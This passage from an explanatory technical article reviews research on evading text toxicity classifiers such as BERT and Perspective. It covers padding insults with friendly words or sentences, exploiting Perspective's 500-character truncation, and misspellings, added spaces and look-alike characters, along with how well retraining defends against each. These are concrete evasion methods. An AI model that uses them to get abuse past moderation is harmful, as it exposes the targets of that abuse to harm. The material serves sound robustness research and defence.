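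Retraining recovered most of the loss for the other six. The CNN+GRU on the Davidson tweets recovered least, reaching only 0.27 against padding from its own harmless training texts. Hateful tweets are so rare in that dataset that retraining probably strengthened the link between the added words and the harmless class.

Gröndahl and colleagues attribute these results to the way classifiers score a text as a whole, even though some hateful material is enough to make a text hateful, however much else it contains.

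### A single friendly word

The same researchers also removed all the spaces from each hateful text and added only one friendly word. F1 fell to 0.01 or less for all five word-based classifiers, and to 0.52 and 0.55 for the two character-based ones.

The friendly word contributed very little to the drop. Removing the spaces alone had already lowered the score to 0.01 or less on the word-based classifiers and to 0.54 and 0.56 on the character-based ones. The researchers added the word in case removing the spaces was not enough, because a word-based classifier treats a text without spaces as one unknown word, and it was hard to predict how each classifier would score that.

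They also gave Perspective nine short insults that Hosseini and colleagues had used in 2017, most of them about politics. The scores started between 0.88 and 0.99. Removing the spaces and adding the friendly word lowered them to between 0.15 and 0.37. Perspective then labelled scores up to 0.40 "unlikely to be considered toxic". Jigsaw had improved the service since 2017, when a set of manual edits brought one of the sentences down to 0.20. The same edits now left it at 0.94.

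Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, tested the two changes separately and together on 240 offensive tweets. Perspective caught 68% of the original tweets. Adding the friendly word lowered that rate by 1 percentage point, removing the spaces lowered it by 34, and doing both lowered it by 38. The low scores from 2018 are therefore weak evidence that friendly words keep Perspective from detecting offensive text.

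Rusert and colleagues also tested the two BERT classifiers that placed first and second in the SemEval-2019 competition. The winner caught 61% of the tweets with or without the friendly word, while the runner-up's share fell from 69% to 55% when the word was added. The runner-up discards function words before scoring, so a single added word makes up more of the remaining text, which may explain part of the difference.

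### Nine positive words and a three-word insult

The most striking results for encoders come from Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023), in *No offence, Bert*. They describe a padded comment as two messages in one, an insult for the human reader and the rest for the software. They took the phrase "I hate you", added up to nine words that a sentiment dictionary rates as strongly positive, and scored the result with 14 openly available English classifiers. The table shows three of these classifiers. ELECTRA is an encoder much like BERT but pre-trained on a different task.

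| Classifier | No padding | 1 word | 3 words | 5 words | 7 words | 9 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.951 | 0.925 | 0.592 | 0.548 | 0.494 | 0.303 |
| RoBERTa | 0.857 | 0.743 | 0.415 | 0.170 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| ELECTRA | 0.898 | 0.730 | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.069 | 0.072 |

Adding two harmless words brought the phrase's score below a threshold of 0.5 for ELECTRA. RoBERTa required three words and BERT seven. BERT required more than RoBERTa mostly because its score started higher. Nine words lowered $z$, the number that the sigmoid turns into a score, by about 3.8 for BERT and about 3.7 for RoBERTa.

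Whole sentences had a much larger effect. One positive sentence of at least 100 characters lowered another RoBERTa classifier's score from 0.962 to 0.001, a fall in $z$ of about 10. It had taken 23 added words to bring the score of a third RoBERTa classifier, from the Skolkovo Institute, below 0.5, but a single sentence lowered it from 0.999 to 0.002. A sentence of that length contains perhaps 17 words, so the amount of text alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Placing the words before the insult worked slightly less well than after it. Announcing that the extra words were for a bot made little difference.

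The researchers found similar drops in other languages. One positive word lowered a Vietnamese classifier's score from 0.996 to 0.008, and nine lowered a Spanish classifier's score from 0.970 to 0.045. (The paper's short table labels the Spanish series as French, but the appendix lists it under a Spanish model's name.) Detoxify's score for a Turkish insult fell only from 0.977 to 0.622, so it would still have flagged the message at a threshold of 0.5. The padding can also be in a different language from the insult. Detoxify's score for an English insult fell from 0.971 to 0.369 with nine Russian words and to 0.455 with nine Turkish ones. A reader who knows only English would skip those words, which makes the two messages even easier to tell apart.

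### Systems that kept flagging the insult

One English classifier barely responded to added words. It builds on MuRIL, an encoder that Google pre-trained on Indian languages, and it still gave a high toxicity score after 252 positive words, when the text reached the model's length limit. It is unclear whether adding sentences would lower its score more, because the text in that test scored only 0.126 before any were added.

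Figures from Berezin and colleagues suggest that Perspective is not vulnerable to added harmless words, although they list it among the vulnerable systems. Its score was 0.899 with one added word, 0.846 with ten and 0.853 with sixteen, and it hardly changed from the eleventh word on. This agrees with the loss of one percentage point that Rusert and colleagues measured. Scores from OpenAI's moderation service fell further between one and sixteen added words, from 0.643 to 0.265 for its "stable" version and from 0.946 to 0.716 for its newest version at the time.

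These results apply only to the versions the researchers tested. Retraining has changed Perspective's scores for identical text, so if a padded insult scores low in one year and high in another, the padding may have little to do with the difference.

### The limits of a one-phrase test

A test on one phrase can prove that a weakness exists. The insult stayed in the text word for word, yet the toxicity score fell below the threshold on most of the classifiers. The method also takes little effort, since it only requires adding nine pleasant words.

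This test cannot show how often padding would work on real comments. It added nine words to the three-word comment "I hate you", and in the same proportion a Wikipedia comment of median length would need 126 extra words. "I hate you" is also a rather mild insult, and several classifiers scored it below 0.5 from the start, so the researchers used a ruder version for those. Comments in real datasets range from faintly rude to grossly abusive, and a fall in $z$ that brings a faintly rude comment below the threshold may leave a grossly abusive one well above it.

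The scores can also jump from one word to the next. A RoBERTa classifier from Facebook stayed at 1.00 through the first seven added words, dropped to 0.03 at the eighth and rose to 0.59 at the ninth. A tester would have judged it robust after seven words and broken after eight. When a classifier still scored above 0.5 after nine words, Berezin and colleagues kept adding words until the score fell below 0.5. This procedure counts a single low score as a success, even if the next word would have reversed it. To average out such jumps, a tester would need many insults and several random sets of words for each.

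### Whole datasets

In one experiment of this broader kind from the same paper, Berezin and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the Wikipedia comments from the first Jigsaw contest. Its F1 on toxic comments fell from 0.80 to 0.79 when 50 positive words were added, and to 0.44 when 15 positive sentences were added. In the one-phrase test, nine words had lowered a different DistilBERT classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.08.

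To see what these F1 values could mean for a moderator, suppose there are 1,000 toxic comments and the classifier starts with precision and recall of 0.80, so it catches 800 of them and raises 200 false alarms. If only the toxic comments are padded, the false alarms stay at 200. The classifier would then catch about 783 toxic comments at an F1 of 0.79, but only about 338 at an F1 of 0.44.

The experiment cannot show whether the sentences worked better than the words because they were grammatical or because they added more text. Fifteen sentences of at least 100 characters come to at least 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, which is about five times as much text as the word test added. A moderator or a simple length rule could easily detect this much padding, although a short insult followed by several paragraphs of cheerful prose would still reach its target.

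An earlier dataset test found smaller losses. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019) fine-tuned BERT on the same Wikipedia comments and, separately, on the tweets from SemEval-2019. A program then padded each text by repeating, at the end, runs of its own words that contained nothing from a long list of toxic terms. On Wikipedia comments, this lowered recall from 0.914 to 0.882, or 32 more missed comments in every 1,000 toxic ones. On tweets, recall fell from 0.721 to 0.650, or about 17 more missed tweets among the 240 offensive ones in the test set.

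This padding was mild, since the added text was neutral rather than positive and never longer than the comment it came from. The paper's other change, altering the spelling of toxic words, lowered recall to 0.608 on Wikipedia comments and 0.313 on tweets. Kurita and colleagues explain that misspelling removes the evidence of toxicity, while padding only dilutes it.

They also checked whether people still found the altered comments toxic, which most studies of padding assume. Ten participants rated 200 comments, each person seeing either the original or a version with both kinds of change. The original received the higher toxicity rating in only 14% of cases, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. The changes therefore seem to affect the classifier far more than the reader, at least for short repeated phrases. Nobody has shown the same for an insult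 followed by 15 cheerful sentences, which some readers might take as a joke or not finish reading.

### Retraining on padded comments

Gröndahl and colleagues had already recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining their older classifiers on padded examples. Berezin and colleagues did the same with DistilBERT, and its F1 returned to the original level whether the padding was words or sentences. They report an F1 of 0.82 on both padded and ordinary comments. In a separate task, the model learned to tell padded toxic comments from unpadded ones with an F1 of 0.99. The padding was evidently easy to recognise, perhaps because it all came from the same sources.

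The protection carried over poorly from one kind of padding to the other. When the researchers trained the model on added words and tested it on added sentences, precision was 0.90 but recall was 0.68, so it missed about a third of the toxic comments. Its F1 of 0.77 was still far better than the unprotected model's 0.44. When they trained it on added sentences and tested it on added words, recall was 0.93 but precision was 0.57, so more than four in ten of its flags were false alarms. Its F1 was 0.71, worse than the 0.79 that the unprotected model achieved against added words.

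The false alarms probably arose because the model learned to treat padding as a sign of toxicity, which can happen if most of the padded comments in its training data are toxic. BERT learned a similar shortcut from spaced-out letters when other researchers fine-tuned it on HateCheck. Berezin and colleagues padded only the toxic comments in some experiments and all comments in others, but they do not say which setup produced the false alarms. They conclude that a single model will not work perfectly against both kinds of padding.

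Kurita and colleagues also had mixed results. Training on repeated phrases raised BERT's recall on padded Wikipedia comments from 0.882 to 0.904, close to the original 0.914, but recall on padded tweets stayed at 0.650. The model may have had too few tweets to learn to ignore the extra text, since it trained on about 13,000 of them, compared with 159,000 Wikipedia comments.

### Few measurements since 2023

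Few recent studies test benign padding on encoder toxicity classifiers, and the main figures still date from 2019 to 2023. The closest newer work covers other tasks, such as spam detection. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT to recognise spam in text messages. They changed a few characters in a handful of spam messages, added stray spaces and finally appended a short polite phrase. The model still caught every message it had caught before, and most scores barely changed. This fits the small effect that 50 added words had on DistilBERT in 2023, but a few spam messages with one short phrase are weak evidence about abuse.

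The choice of threshold may matter as much as the model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a detector that averages harm scores across a prompt. The detector caught only 6% of harmful prompts after eight harmless sentences were added, but with a recalibrated threshold it caught all of them, even with 256 added sentences.

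## Why does added text change the decision?

Added text can lower a toxicity score in four ways. Friendly words can count as evidence that a comment is harmless. Extra words, even neutral ones, can reduce the insult's weight in the model's summary of the text. The longer text may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the score hard to predict. And if the text exceeds a length limit, the software may cut off the insult before the model processes it. These causes need different remedies, but most experiments with harmless added text mix several of them.

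### Friendly words as evidence of harmlessness

Berezin and colleagues attribute the effect to training labels that apply to a whole text. Training therefore links every word in a comment to that comment's label, so friendly words become linked to the harmless class.

The calculation for the word "gay" also works in this direction. Suppose that 200 of the same 10,000 invented comments contain "wonderful", and only 4 of these are toxic. In the simple classifier with one weight per word, the weight of "wonderful" settles at

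$$w=\ln\frac{4}{196}-\ln\frac{796}{9004}\approx -3.892+2.426=-1.466$$

An insult with $z = 2$ scores 0.88. Adding "wonderful" lowers the score to 0.63, and a second word with the same weight lowers it to 0.28.

People who call something "wonderful" seldom insult anyone in the same comment, so a classifier that gives each word a fixed weight correctly learns from its training data to treat the word as evidence against toxicity. The word stops being good evidence once somebody adds it to change the score. BERT doesn't give each word a fixed weight, but its final layer still computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the [CLS] vector, so signs of friendliness can offset signs of hostility.

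The content of an addition can also push a score up. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) added one of two hashtags, "#Israel" or "#Juden" (German for "Jews"), to the end of 679 texts and scored them with Perspective. Almost all the scores rose, by as much as 0.7 for the attribute "identity attack", and "#Juden" raised them more than "#Israel". Neither hashtag is abusive in itself, and one more word hardly changes the length of a text, so an increase this large must come from the word's associations.

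### Dilution

Neutral words can lower a score too. Take one attention head that builds the summary vector from a text with a single informative token, the insult, and $m$ filler tokens. The insult has an attention score of $a$ (the scaled dot product of query and key) and each filler token has a score of $b$. The softmax then gives the insult a weight of

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+m\,e^{b}}=\frac{1}{1+m\,e^{-(a-b)}}$$

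The insult's weight depends only on the gap $a - b$ and the number of filler tokens, $m$. Mean pooling averages all token vectors, so every token has the same weight and the insult's weight is $1/(1+m)$, which is the same formula with a gap of 0.

To turn these weights into toxicity scores, suppose that the insult adds $6\alpha$ to $z$, the filler adds nothing, and the constant is −2.

| Filler tokens | Weight of insult, gap of 3 | Toxicity score | Weight of insult, mean pooling | Toxicity score |
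|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.12 |

Fifty filler tokens are enough to bring the attention head's score below a threshold of 0.5, even though the filler contains no evidence of harmlessness. Mean pooling tolerates far less filler. Ten filler tokens lower its score as much as 200 lower the attention head's, because a gap of 3 multiplies the tolerable amount of filler by $e^3$, or about 20. The detector that missed most harmful prompts after eight sentences were added used an average of this kind.

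To keep half its weight among $m$ filler tokens, the insult needs a gap of $\ln m$, which is 3.9 for 50 tokens and 5.3 for 200. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves that, in general, the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so any fixed gap is eventually too small.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that a transformer with a finite vocabulary produces attention scores only within fixed bounds. If the highest and lowest scores differ by $\delta$, no token in a text of $n$ tokens can have an attention weight above $e^{\delta}/n$, so every weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows. They also ran about 4,000 tokens of program code through two of Google's Gemma language models. The average $\delta$ across heads was 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other, though individual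 heads ranged from 0.09 to 33.

With a spread of 5.7, an attention head could give one token half its weight against about 300 filler tokens. BERT's limit leaves room for 509 filler tokens beside a one-token insult and the two special tokens, and the insult would still get a weight of 0.37. These are best cases, because the spread is measured from the lowest score and a typical filler token will score higher. Gemma is also a different kind of model from BERT. Still, the figures suggest that the invented gap of 3 is somewhat pessimistic, and that text reaches BERT's length limit before the effect the theorem describes makes a sharp head useless.

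BERT lacks two features that can help attention stay on the important tokens as a text gets longer. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses one of them, a replacement for the softmax called α-entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens whose scores are far enough below the highest. Filler that scores this low takes no weight from the important tokens, however long the text is. The other is a softmax that becomes sharper as the input grows. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a sharpness setting tuned for tables of 8 cards failed from 48 cards upwards, while one that increased with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

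### How a model with many layers can escape dilution

The calculation describes one head with fixed attention scores. BERT has 144 heads across twelve layers, and each layer computes new attention scores from vectors that already reflect the context. This gives the model several ways to preserve information about the insult.

Each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives, so the insult's token keeps most of its information however long the text is, and a later attention head can still attend to it. Filler tokens can also pick up information about the insult in an early layer, in which case even a uniform average over all tokens in the last layer contains many traces of it. The feed-forward networks between the attention steps can then amplify a weak trace into a strong signal.

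Clark and colleagues found that some heads in pre-trained BERT concentrate their attention on particular tokens. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, on average. Another links direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy, and when it processes words that are not nouns, it attends mostly to the separator token at the end of a text. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention goes to such separators, and changing that amount hardly alters BERT's output. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to separators to avoid affecting the output when its function doesn't apply. A head that responds to insults could do the same when it processes filler, but whether fine-tuning for toxicity produces such heads is an open question. Added text could also dilute an insult's influence at the final step, because [CLS] attends very broadly in the last layer of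 pre-trained BERT.

The pooling method also matters. If a model keeps only the largest value in each dimension, neutral filler cannot reduce what the insult contributed. The small convolutional networks that Jigsaw distilled from BERT pool this way, which may be why added words barely changed Perspective's score for a short insult.

At least one BERT-style classifier, the English one built on MuRIL, seems to avoid this dilution. It still gave a high toxicity score after 252 words were added to an insult, although with a gap of 3 the insult would keep only 7% of the weight, counting one token per word.

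### Unfamiliar length and style

A classifier's scores are most reliable for texts like those it was trained on. The tweets about refugees and Muslims that Gröndahl and colleagues used were at most 48 words long, and the racist and sexist tweets at most 45. Padding brought a typical tweet to about 50 words, longer than any tweet in either dataset. Length alone could therefore explain part of the drop in F1 on these tweets.

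The same explanation fails for the Wikipedia comments. Half of them are between 20 and 89 words long, and average padding lengthens a median comment from 42 words to about 72, which is ordinary for the dataset. The two character-based classifiers still lost about a third of their F1.

A text of familiar length can still be written in an unfamiliar style. Few people write an insult followed by a list of unconnected adjectives, so the model had no labelled examples of such text to learn from. This may explain the erratic scores in the one-phrase tests. One multilingual classifier scored an insult 0.74 on its own, 0.01 with three added words, 0.44 with six and 0.25 with nine. The newest version of OpenAI's moderation service at the time scored an English insult 0.872 on its own, 0.981 with one positive German word and 0.489 with nine.

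Dilution cannot produce such swings. In the calculation above, going from seven filler tokens to eight lowers the insult's weight only from 0.74 to 0.72, and more filler never raises it. Friendly evidence alone could explain the swings only if the classifier treated some of the positive words as signs of abuse. That is possible, but an unstable response to an odd text seems the simpler explanation.

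### Truncation

In the remaining case, the model never processes the insult. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, two of them special tokens, which leaves 510 for the comment, or roughly 400 words. An insult after that point has no effect on the score, however well the developers trained the model. Comments rarely reach this length without added text. In the Wikipedia data, three quarters have 89 words or fewer.

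Perspective's limit was much lower. In *Hacker's Paradise* (2023), Talas and Hutchings used the service to score 1,888 posts of song lyrics from a cybercrime forum. One of the 120 posts they labelled by hand was full of swear words but scored only 0.18. Its author had opened with a few harmless lines of personal opinion, apparently without meaning to hide anything. When the researchers removed those lines, the score rose to 0.63.

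Talas and Hutchings then put increasing amounts of harmless placeholder text in front of all 120 posts. Scores fell as the added text grew. With 501 characters or more, every post scored 0.09, the same as the placeholder text alone. With 501 blank spaces instead, every post scored 0.14. Perspective had evidently used only the first 501 characters, although it accepted requests of up to 20 kilobytes and its responses listed a span that covered the whole text. They reported the limit to the Perspective team.

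The shorter additions in this test don't isolate the effect of dilution. The posts averaged 1,054 characters, and fewer than a quarter fit within Perspective's 500-character limit, so Perspective already left part of most posts unscored. Putting 200 harmless characters in front of one of these longer posts also pushed 200 characters of lyrics past the limit, so the text Perspective scored had less abuse as well as more filler.

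The limit also affects studies that used Perspective to measure toxicity in long texts, since their scores describe only the openings. A model with a longer limit, such as ModernBERT (8,192 tokens), truncates fewer texts but allows more dilution. At a gap of 3, an insult among 8,000 filler tokens would have a weight of 0.0025.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different response when a tester changes the filler and keeps the insult the same.

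| Change to the filler | Friendly evidence | Dilution | Unfamiliar text | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instead of friendly, same length and style | Score falls less | Same fall | Similar fall | Same fall |
| Before the insult instead of after it | Little difference | Little difference | Could go either way | Insult drops out only if the filler comes first |
| More of it | Score keeps falling | Score falls ever more slowly, towards that of the filler alone | Score jumps up and down | No effect up to the limit, then the score of the filler alone |

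Gröndahl and colleagues came close to the comparison in the first row, since they added common words and words from harmless training texts in equal amounts. For the character-based logistic regression, common words alone caused 0.27 of the 0.28 drop in F1, so whether the words were typical of harmless comments made almost no difference. For the LSTM, common words caused 0.43 of a 0.55 drop. For the CNN+GRU trained on the same tweets as the LSTM, they caused 0.12 of a 0.26 drop, so the words' association with harmless texts accounted for about half of it. These shares overstate the effect of the amount of added text if common words are themselves more typical of harmless texts. All three models are also older than BERT.

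For encoders, the evidence comes from separate studies. Kurita and colleagues added only neutral text, which lowered BERT's recall by at most 7 percentage points. Berezin and colleagues added only positive text, and one sentence lowered $z$ by about 10 on a RoBERTa classifier. Under the dilution formula with a gap of 3, a sentence of 17 tokens would leave the insult with more than half its weight. The positive sentences were grammatical and came from film reviews, so they were less odd than a list of adjectives, yet they worked better. Friendly evidence is therefore the most likely main cause when a short addition makes a score fall sharply. A test with a neutral sentence of the same length could still prove this wrong, because the insult was only a few words long and almost any added sentence would have changed the character of the text.

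With several hundred added words, the causes are harder to separate. Adding 50 positive words hardly affected DistilBERT on a whole dataset, but adding 15 positive sentences did. Those sentences added more friendly content and more tokens, and also made the texts a less familiar length. Successful retraining doesn't show which cause is responsible either, because padded examples with correct labels can weaken the link between friendly words and harmlessness, teach the attention heads to ignore filler, and make long texts familiar. A direct test would add friendly and neutral text of equal length to several hundred toxic comments, both before and after the insult, while keeping every text under the length limit.

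### Padding tokens

The filler symbol [PAD], which evens out the lengths of texts processed together, does not dilute an insult as benign padding does, because the attention mask hides it from the model. As Kim and Park (2026) describe in *MaBERT*, the software adds a large negative number to the attention score of every [PAD] token before the softmax. In the dilution formula, this makes $e^b$ practically zero for those tokens, so even 300 of them take no weight from the insult. Pooling must also exclude the [PAD] vectors, because including them in an average would dilute the result. State-space layers, which process tokens in sequence and update a running memory, have no softmax, so Kim and Park set the padded positions to zero before and after each layer.

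Even with a mask, filler can change the positions of the real tokens. BERT software normally puts the filler on the right, so a ten-token comment occupies positions 0 to 9 whether the row is 16 or 128 tokens wide. If the filler is on the left and the software counts positions from the start of the row, the same comment occupies positions 6 to 15 in the 16-token row and 118 to 127 in the 128-token row. A model that adds a learned vector for each position then receives different input for the same text.

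In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 classifiers from scratch, based on either BERT or GPT-2, a model that generates text from left to right. They kept the 158 that clearly beat guessing and changed only the width of the padded rows. This never changed the label in 176,778 comparisons with right-padded BERT classifiers, but it did in 35,591 of 176,778 comparisons (20.1%) with left-padded GPT-2 classifiers.

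Further tests identified position numbering as the cause. When the researchers numbered only the real tokens, in both training and use, none of 25,986 GPT-2 comparisons changed label. When they gave the same models position numbers that depended on the padded width, 5,769 did. Qwen3, a newer language model that encodes the distances between tokens, changed no labels even with padding on the left. A BERT-style classifier with ordinary right-hand padding is safe from this effect because the padding doesn't change the real tokens' position numbers.

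A text's score can change even when its label stays the same. Computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can depend on the batch size, which is the number of texts they process together. At full precision, Kasa and colleagues found that changing the batch size moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. With bf16, a 16-bit number format that saves time and memory, it moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points. That extreme change came from how the software grouped texts, not from [PAD].

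BERT was much steadier. In 192 comparisons, switching from full precision to bf16 changed no labels and moved the raw outputs by at most 0.028. By comparison, adding nine friendly words lowered $z$ by about 3.8 in a BERT toxicity classifier. But a moderation site acts on a threshold, and across the models tested, changes in padding or precision altered threshold decisions more often than labels. These tests used film reviews, news topics and expressions of emotion, so the rates may differ for toxic comments.

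### Should harmless text ever lower a score?

Gröndahl and colleagues point out that hate speech detection is lopsided in a way that many other classification tasks are not. Adding hateful material to an ordinary text makes it hateful, but adding ordinary material to a hateful text may leave it as hateful as before. This suggests a property that a good toxicity classifier should have. If $f$ is the score, $x$ the original text and $u$ a harmless addition, then

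$$f(x+u)\ \ge\ f(x)$$

Harmless additions should never lower the toxicity score. Each successful padding test violates this property. The German hashtags raised the score instead, which does not violate the property but is still an error because the hashtags are neutral.

The rule is too strict if it covers every harmless addition, though, because added words can change what the original words mean. "I hate you" is hostile, but "I hate you leaving so early" is affectionate. Someone who writes "'You are an idiot' is what he told me, so I reported him" is quoting another person's insult. Counter-speech can also quote what it objects to, as in "'Newcomers are stupid' is a lazy thing to say, and it's false". A classifier that follows the strict rule and flags the quoted sentence alone would have to flag the objection too. Existing systems already make this mistake. The two BERT models tested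 on HateCheck flagged about 70% of counter-speech, and Hartmann and colleagues list counter-speech among the cases where Perspective's failures are most pronounced.

A lower score is less clearly a mistake when the added text retracts the insult. In "You're an idiot. Sorry, I misread your post and you were right", the insult is real and its target will read it, but many raters would probably judge the whole comment more mildly than the insult alone. A somewhat lower score would then predict their judgment accurately. The site still has to decide whether an apology should also save the comment from removal.

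It is more defensible to require a stable score only when the added text is unrelated, meaning that it does not continue, quote, deny or withdraw the abusive message. The requirement should also allow for small rounding differences. A test set needs pairs that add unrelated filler to an insult, where the score should stay about the same, and pairs that place the insult inside a quotation or objection, where the score may fall.

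It is difficult for a classifier to flag insults despite added friendly text while making exceptions for insults that the writer is only quoting or rejecting. A system that scored each sentence separately and kept the highest score would prevent added text from lowering the score, but it couldn't recognise when the next sentence rejects the insult. A model has to process the two sentences together to do that, which means friendly filler can lower the score. An abuser can also imitate the exceptions, for instance by putting quotation marks around their own insult.

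## Why do misspellings, spacing and look-alike characters hide abuse?

Misspelling an insult changes the word itself, and in tests by Kurita and colleagues it reduced BERT's recall far more than adding text around the insult did. Most people easily read "stuipd" as "stupid", but BERT may split the two spellings into entirely different tokens.

### One familiar token becomes several rare ones

BERT's tokenizer splits a word by taking the longest piece at its start that is in the vocabulary, then doing the same with the rest. "Stupid" is common enough to have its own entry, but "stuipd" isn't, so it might be split into "stu", "ip" and "d". These pieces also occur in names, abbreviations and unrelated rare words, so fine-tuning does little to link them with abuse.

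Suppose that, in the simple classifier with one weight per token, "stupid" has a weight of 3 and the rest of a comment adds up to −1.5. The comment then has $z = 1.5$ and scores 0.82. If the three pieces of the misspelt word have weights near zero, $z$ drops to about −1.5 and the score to about 0.18. Adding fifty neutral words to the original comment would not change its score, because their weights are zero.

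BERT can make up for some of the loss. Its attention layers combine neighbouring pieces, and it learned in pre-training to guess hidden words from their context. In "You are too stuipd to vote", the other words suggest an insult, but a two-word comment provides much less context.

Spaces between the letters turn "stupid" into six single-letter tokens. A full stop inside the word also breaks it up, because BERT's software splits text at punctuation. A look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one, breaks the word into pieces if the vocabulary contains that character. If it doesn't, the software replaces the whole word with the same "unknown" token it uses for every word it cannot build, so an insult and a compliment disguised this way would give the model the same input.

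*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) measured how keyboard typos affect a BERT model that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative. The model classified 92.9% of the original sentences correctly. One typo in the most influential word of each sentence lowered this to about 70%, while one in the least influential word lowered it only to 91.7%. In one sentence, a wrong last letter in "inspire" made the model split the word into "ins", "pi" and "rd". Hitting the wrong key did the most harm, and adding extra letters did the least because it often leaves familiar pieces of the word intact.

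People had far less trouble. Ten participants had three seconds to read each sentence, and they noticed a typo in the most influential word in only about 16 of 100 sentences. The study concerns sentiment, but toxicity often depends on a single word too, so an abuse classifier probably has the same weakness.

### Character and byte input

Some models process text one character at a time. Swapping two letters of "stupid" then changes only two of the six input units. With enough examples, such a model can learn that nearly identical sequences tend to mean the same thing. Character input also explains why two of the older classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues tested still partly worked on text without spaces, while the word-based ones failed.

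Other models take bytes, the units in which computers store text, as input. An ordinary Latin letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter takes two, so "stupid" with one Cyrillic letter has seven bytes, five of them unchanged. A byte model such as Charformer, which Perspective uses for some languages, never needs an unknown token. But the bytes of two look-alike letters don't resemble each other, so the model still has to learn from examples that people read them as the same letter. RoBERTa combines the two approaches by building its word pieces from bytes. This avoids the unknown token, but a misspelling still breaks a familiar word into rare pieces.

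Sun and colleagues provide only weak evidence that character input helps against typos. They tested the typos on two older neural networks, one using only word vectors and the other also using character information. Accuracy fell from 85.4% to 79.0% for the first and from 85.7% to 79.8% for the second, so character information reduced the loss by about half a percentage point. Both networks lost much less accuracy than BERT, but the researchers had picked the typos to mislead BERT, so only the comparison between the two older networks is fair.

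The way software prepares the text can matter more than the model. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) took texts that the classifiers had caught and used a program to replace letters with accented versions. Between 99% and 100% of the altered texts got past RoBERTa, but only 1% to 13% got past a version of BERT whose software converts text to lower case and strips accents. When the researchers stripped the accents before RoBERTa processed the text, the share that got past it fell to between 5% and 17%. Capital letters in the middle of a word have a similar effect, because they break up the word for RoBERTa but not for this version of BERT.

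### The first demonstration, in 2017

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, first showed this weakness in Perspective, the year before BERT appeared. They took nine phrases with toxicity scores between 79% and 91% from Perspective's demonstration website and changed only the abusive words, by adding a dot, spacing out the letters, repeating a letter or swapping two. The scores fell to between 2% and 20%. Swapping two letters in "It's stupid and wrong" lowered its score from 89% to 17%.

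Adding "not" to each phrase reversed its meaning, but Perspective's toxicity scores stayed between 65% and 84%. "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%. Perspective evidently responded more to the correctly spelt word than to the meaning of the sentence. Perspective gave most misspelt and random words the same score of 34%, perhaps because it treated them all as one unknown word.

Nine phrases that researchers altered by hand cannot show how often ordinary misspellings would evade detection. Hosseini and colleagues note that Perspective was fairly robust to random changes. Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017) carried the project's response that users could submit corrections to help improve the model.

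The model did improve on these examples, as the 2018 retest by Gröndahl and colleagues had already suggested. In 2022, Ye, Le and Lee rescored two of the altered phrases for *NoisyHate* (2023). The phrases had scored 0.20 and 0.13 in 2017 and now scored 0.88 and 0.86. Two altered sentences from other papers rose from 0.07 and 0.27 to 0.55 and 0.74. But well-known examples are the easiest to fix, and Jigsaw may have trained its models on them, so a better test would use new sentences.

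### HateCheck's spelling tests

Five of the 18 tests for hateful content in HateCheck (2020) use altered spelling, and those five contain 760 cases. The table shows the percentage that each system caught, with plain statements of hate in the first row for comparison.

| | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements of hate | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 |
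| Letters missing | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 |
| Spaces between words missing | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 |
| Spaces added between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 |
| Numbers in place of letters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 |

Added spaces and numbers hurt the BERT models most, and both missed more than half of these cases. Perspective did much better on every spelling test, but it missed about a quarter of the hate with added spaces and almost a third of the hate with numbers. The table leaves out SiftNinja, which missed most hate however it was spelt.

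Comparing the spelling tests with the first row exaggerates the effect of spelling, because the plain statements are among the easiest cases in HateCheck. Perspective, for example, caught only 66.0% of the hateful sentences that contained a slur in ordinary spelling. A fairer baseline is the average over all 13 tests for hate in ordinary spelling, which, calculated from Röttger and colleagues' figures, is 83% and 73% for the BERT models and 95% for Perspective. The corresponding figures for the five spelling tests together are 57%, 47% and 76%. Altered spelling therefore lowered detection by between 19 and 27 percentage points.

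The BERT models may have flagged some of the altered sentences because of the name of a group rather than the misspelt word. The model trained on the Founta data flagged 41% of neutral statements that merely name a group, and only 38% of hateful sentences with added spaces. We would expect this if the model got almost no information from the spaced-out words, although the two tests use different sentences. Perspective flagged 16% of the neutral statements and 74% of the spaced-out hateful sentences, so it must have recognised many of the altered words.

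### Other languages and scripts

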